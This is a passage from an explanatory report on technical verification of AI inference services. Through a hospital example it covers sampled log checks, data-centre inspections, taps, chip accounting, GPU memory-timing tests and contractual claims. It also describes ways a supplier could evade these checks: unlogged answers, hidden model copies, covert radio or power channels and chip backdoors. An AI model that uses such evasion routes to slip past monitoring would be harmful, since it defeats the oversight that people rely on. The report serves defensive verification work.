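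Cankaya's fallback plan is to replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, if the proofs mature. The supplier would then have to prove only the sampled answers, which would take much less computation than proving every answer.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction q of the logged answers break a rule and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − q of landing on an answer that follows the rule, so the chance that all n do is (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is

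1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 0.1% of the answers skipped filter G, then q = 0.001. With 3,000 checks, 0.999^3000 is about 0.05, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. With 300 checks, the chance is 26%.

The size of the log hardly affects this result. At 10,000 answers a day, the supplier produces 310,000 in March, and 3,000 checks cover about 1% of them. The same number of checks would work just as well for the fleet Cankaya considers, which has 200,000 GPUs and handles 17 billion requests a day. But the number of violations that could go unnoticed grows with the log, because 0.1% is 310 answers in March for the hospital's supplier and 17 million requests a day for the fleet.

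Sampling is poor at finding rare violations. If only three of the 310,000 answers skipped the filter, 3,000 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding one. The formula holds only if every check detects the violation when there is one. If re-running an answer detects only half of the violations, the effective q is 0.0005 and the chance of finding one falls from 95% to 78%. The verifier must also choose the sample after the supplier has committed to the log, since a supplier that knew the choice in advance could make sure those entries showed no violations.

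A sample drawn from the log cannot include an answer that was never logged. If the supplier sends out unfiltered answers without logging them, even a verifier who checks the entire log will find nothing wrong.

The completeness of the log therefore needs its own evidence. In Cankaya's design, the tap provides this by hashing everything that crosses the cable, so in principle the supplier has to explain all of it. But these cables also carry remote logins, file transfers and other traffic unrelated to answers, and Cankaya leaves open how much of it a supplier could explain. The tap also can't show that there are no other cables, so someone has to check for them in person.

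### Inspections and enclosures

Arms-control inspectors already check that buildings contain the declared equipment, and Harack and colleagues expect the same methods to work for data centres. Inspectors compare the machines and their connections with an agreed design, then add seals, cameras and other sensors that would reveal tampering. After a thorough first visit, they return at random times, when the operator wants to change something, or when the verifier asks them to. Most kinds of seal reveal nothing about the computations inside, so a supplier has little reason to refuse them.

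An inspector might find a second network cable or a modem, neither of which would appear in an attestation report. The hospital has to trust the inspector's skill and honesty, as well as the seals and cameras between visits. Inspection is much weaker evidence about the inside of a chip. Cankaya cites a hardware backdoor that researchers made by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding parts or changing the layout, and recommends treating the other side's chips as untrusted even after an inspection.

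A server can also send signals by radio or through its power line. Cankaya considers limiting such channels to below kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. As with Lampson's covert channels, a limit that protects the supplier's weights may be far too high for the hospital's data, since one kilobit per second could carry nearly 11 megabytes of patient records a day.

The verifier and supplier also have to decide how much equipment to put behind one boundary. Harack and colleagues compare several sizes, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers where taps could go:

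| Enclosure | What it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Models small enough to run on a single chip | Tapping a chip's own connections would be very difficult |
| Pod of dozens to hundreds of chips | Claims about a training step or an exchange with a model | Chips fail often, and each repair may need an inspector |
| Shipping container with one or more pods | Military systems whose location must stay secret | Repairs may mean a trip back to the inspection site, and sensor data could reveal the location |
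| Whole data centre | Claims about everything that enters or leaves the building | Recording all the traffic between the chips inside is impractical |

Harack and colleagues call the container idea highly speculative. They also suggest placing one enclosure inside another, so that a hidden message would have to get past the taps on both the pod and the building. They warn that a supplier could still hide data in the last digits of ordinary outputs. They don't think their scheme is enough for AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, so the hospital's search tool would need separate checks.

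For the hospital's eight-GPU server, the nearest equivalent is a small pod in a locked cage, with one tapped network cable. Replacing a broken GPU requires opening the cage, so an inspector should be present and reseal it afterwards.

The supplier could also install the server in the hospital's building, with no outside connection. The hospital would then control the doors and cables, which would do much to settle the closure clause for that server. But the hospital would also have physical access to a machine holding the supplier's weights, so the supplier would have to worry about the memory attacks that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated.

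### Counting chips and accounting for their time

A sealed cage gives no evidence about a second copy of the model on another server. To look for one, a verifier could inventory the supplier's AI chips and compare the purchase records with an inspector's count and the identifiers in attestation evidence. According to Harack and colleagues, governments could track new chips because only a few companies make them, but many untracked chips are already in circulation. Ansari points out that export controls on AI chips also assume somebody can tell where the chips end up after a sale, but provide no way to do so.

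An inventory relies on the records of manufacturers and sellers, and it misses chips that the supplier rents or buys through someone else. How much this matters depends on the claim. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so an inventory that misses a few dozen could still be useful. But three B200 GPUs like those in the hospital's server could hold a 400-gigabyte model, so an inventory would have to be almost perfect to rule out a second copy.

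Harack and colleagues suggest keeping account of computing time, which works only for chips that the verifier already knows about. Cloud companies already have some of the necessary records because they track chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, and Ansari rates this source as usable now. But the verifier has to trust the cloud company's records, which don't cover other companies' clouds or the supplier's own machines.

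It is harder to work out how many of those chip-hours went into producing the logged answers. Cankaya only sketches this part of the design, suggesting that re-running sampled work would show how efficiently the GPUs were operating and that the verifier could then compare expected with actual output.

Other ways to monitor computing time are too coarse for the hospital or don't exist yet. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The software also wouldn't distinguish filtered answers from unfiltered ones. Nvidia's H100 counts arithmetic operations, but its counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to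 develop tamper-resistant meters, which would then take another four years to reach enough machines.

### Experiments on GPU timing and memory

Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of their timing puzzles on two Nvidia GPUs, the older T4 and the H100. They ran language models alongside the puzzles to act as the hidden work:

| Puzzle | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash is below a target | T4 | Solving times varied widely; a 9-gigabyte model slowed them more than a 2-gigabyte one |
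| Long chains of squarings that the GPU must do in order | T4 | Times varied much less, and hidden models still changed them |
| Large matrix multiplications | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Hash of data stored in the GPU's memory | H100 | Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was elsewhere |

The memory test gave the clearest result. The verifier first fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data. It then sends a fresh random number at an unpredictable moment in the next two minutes, and the GPU has to compute a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data into the host's ordinary memory to make room for another model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, it was easy to tell whether the data had been moved. When the researchers loaded a 72-billion-parameter model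 alongside the data, part of the data spilled out of the GPU's memory and the delay was visible.

Unlike the other three tests, which ran continuously, the memory test had little effect on power use or the speed of the legitimate model, because the GPU has to respond only occasionally. But the test takes up memory that the supplier may need for model M. The verifier would have to fill only the spare memory, which requires knowing how much M actually uses.

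Monfared and colleagues didn't set a threshold for failing the test or measure how often it would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. A regulator would need those error rates before acting on a result. Another GPU of the same type can also answer the test, but this is a lesser problem because that GPU has to set aside its own memory to hold the data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a related check for a whole cluster, in which taps upload enough data to fill the memory and then retrieve it. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its disks would take hours. The verifier also has to rule out that the data is stored on a neighbouring server. Fetching it from a neighbour should add one or two millionths of a second, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this delay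 between servers.

### The four clauses as bounded claims

With this evidence, the supplier can replace its four clauses with claims somebody can check. The new claims below assume that the supplier rents one server, S, from an unrelated cloud company, serves the same integer version of M that it uses in its proofs, and sends an attestation report with every answer. They also assume that an independent reviewer has read release 12 of the server's software.

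| Clause | Exact wording | Evidence | Time covered | Keys and policy relied on | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Each answer that the hospital accepted came from the weights behind commitment c, running under release 12, in response to the prompt in its report." | A report for each answer, covering the hospital's nonce, the conversation, the answer and c | 1 to 31 March | Intel's and Nvidia's root keys; the hospital's strict policy, with S on its list of approved machines | Answers without a valid report; flaws that the reviewer missed; reports forged with a stolen key |
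| Test | "The model behind c, which we published on 1 March, scored at least 95% on all 1,000 questions in version 2 of test T, which we first received on 2 March." | A zero-knowledge proof for each answer, which the regulator then marked | No end date as a fact about c; the regulator accepts it for the service until 31 March | No hardware keys; the proof system's assumptions, and a circuit and verification key that the regulator derived itself | Other questions; the effect of filter G; whether T is a good test of safety |
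| Filter | "Each answer that the hospital accepted passed version 4 of filter G before release 12 signed it." | The same reports, and the hospital's record that it discarded all other answers | 1 to 31 March | As for identity, with the hash of G's code and weights as a reference value | Answers to anyone else; unsafe answers that G fails to recognise |
| Closure | "On 14 March, the inspector found three interfaces on S: the hospital's network cable, a management port and the power supply. She disconnected and sealed the port. Until 31 March, the tap on the cable recorded traffic only to and from the hospital. We assume that the seals and the tap worked and that S contains no hidden transmitter." | The inspection report, the seal check on 31 March and the tap's record | The inspection on 14 March; seals and tap from then until 31 March | The inspector's signature; the tap's signing key; the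 agreed list of interfaces and addresses | 1 to 13 March; other copies of M; signals through timing, power or radio; what the hospital's own software does with the answers |

Some of the claims can fail while others hold. If somebody copies the processor's signing key, the hospital loses its evidence for the identity and filter claims. The test claim still holds because it doesn't rely on the hardware. The closure claim relies on the inspector and the tap, so it also holds unless somebody broke a seal to reach the key.

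The inspection also strengthens the identity and filter claims. An inspector who opens the server can look for a device like the one Chuang and colleagues used to extract Intel's key, and an unbroken seal is then evidence that nobody has installed one since. But somebody could have copied the key and removed the device before the inspection. The hospital would do better to have the server inspected and sealed before it sends the first prompt, which would also remove the gap from 1 to 13 March.

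### What the law asks for

The claims that current law requires are much less precise than these. The EU relies on training totals that developers report themselves, and Ansari found the same in the American and British approaches to computing power. None of the three had an independent technical way to check the figures. The American rules were part of an executive order that has since been revoked, and the UK's government institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

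The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that exceed the training threshold to document and evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A developer could include a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation result in that documentation, but the regulator or an auditor would probably decide how much weight to give it.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari notes that the threshold applies to training and does not cover inference. A supplier could report its training total correctly without giving the hospital any evidence about which model answers its prompts or whether a filter runs. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which require evidence of compliance, may be more relevant to a medical product.

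For now, a hospital that wants claims like those in the table should write them into its contract. The contract should specify the appraisal policy, the expiry dates and who pays for the checks, and give the hospital the right to send an inspector and install a tap. The cloud company must also agree to the inspection and the tap, because the supplier can't grant access to a building it doesn't own.
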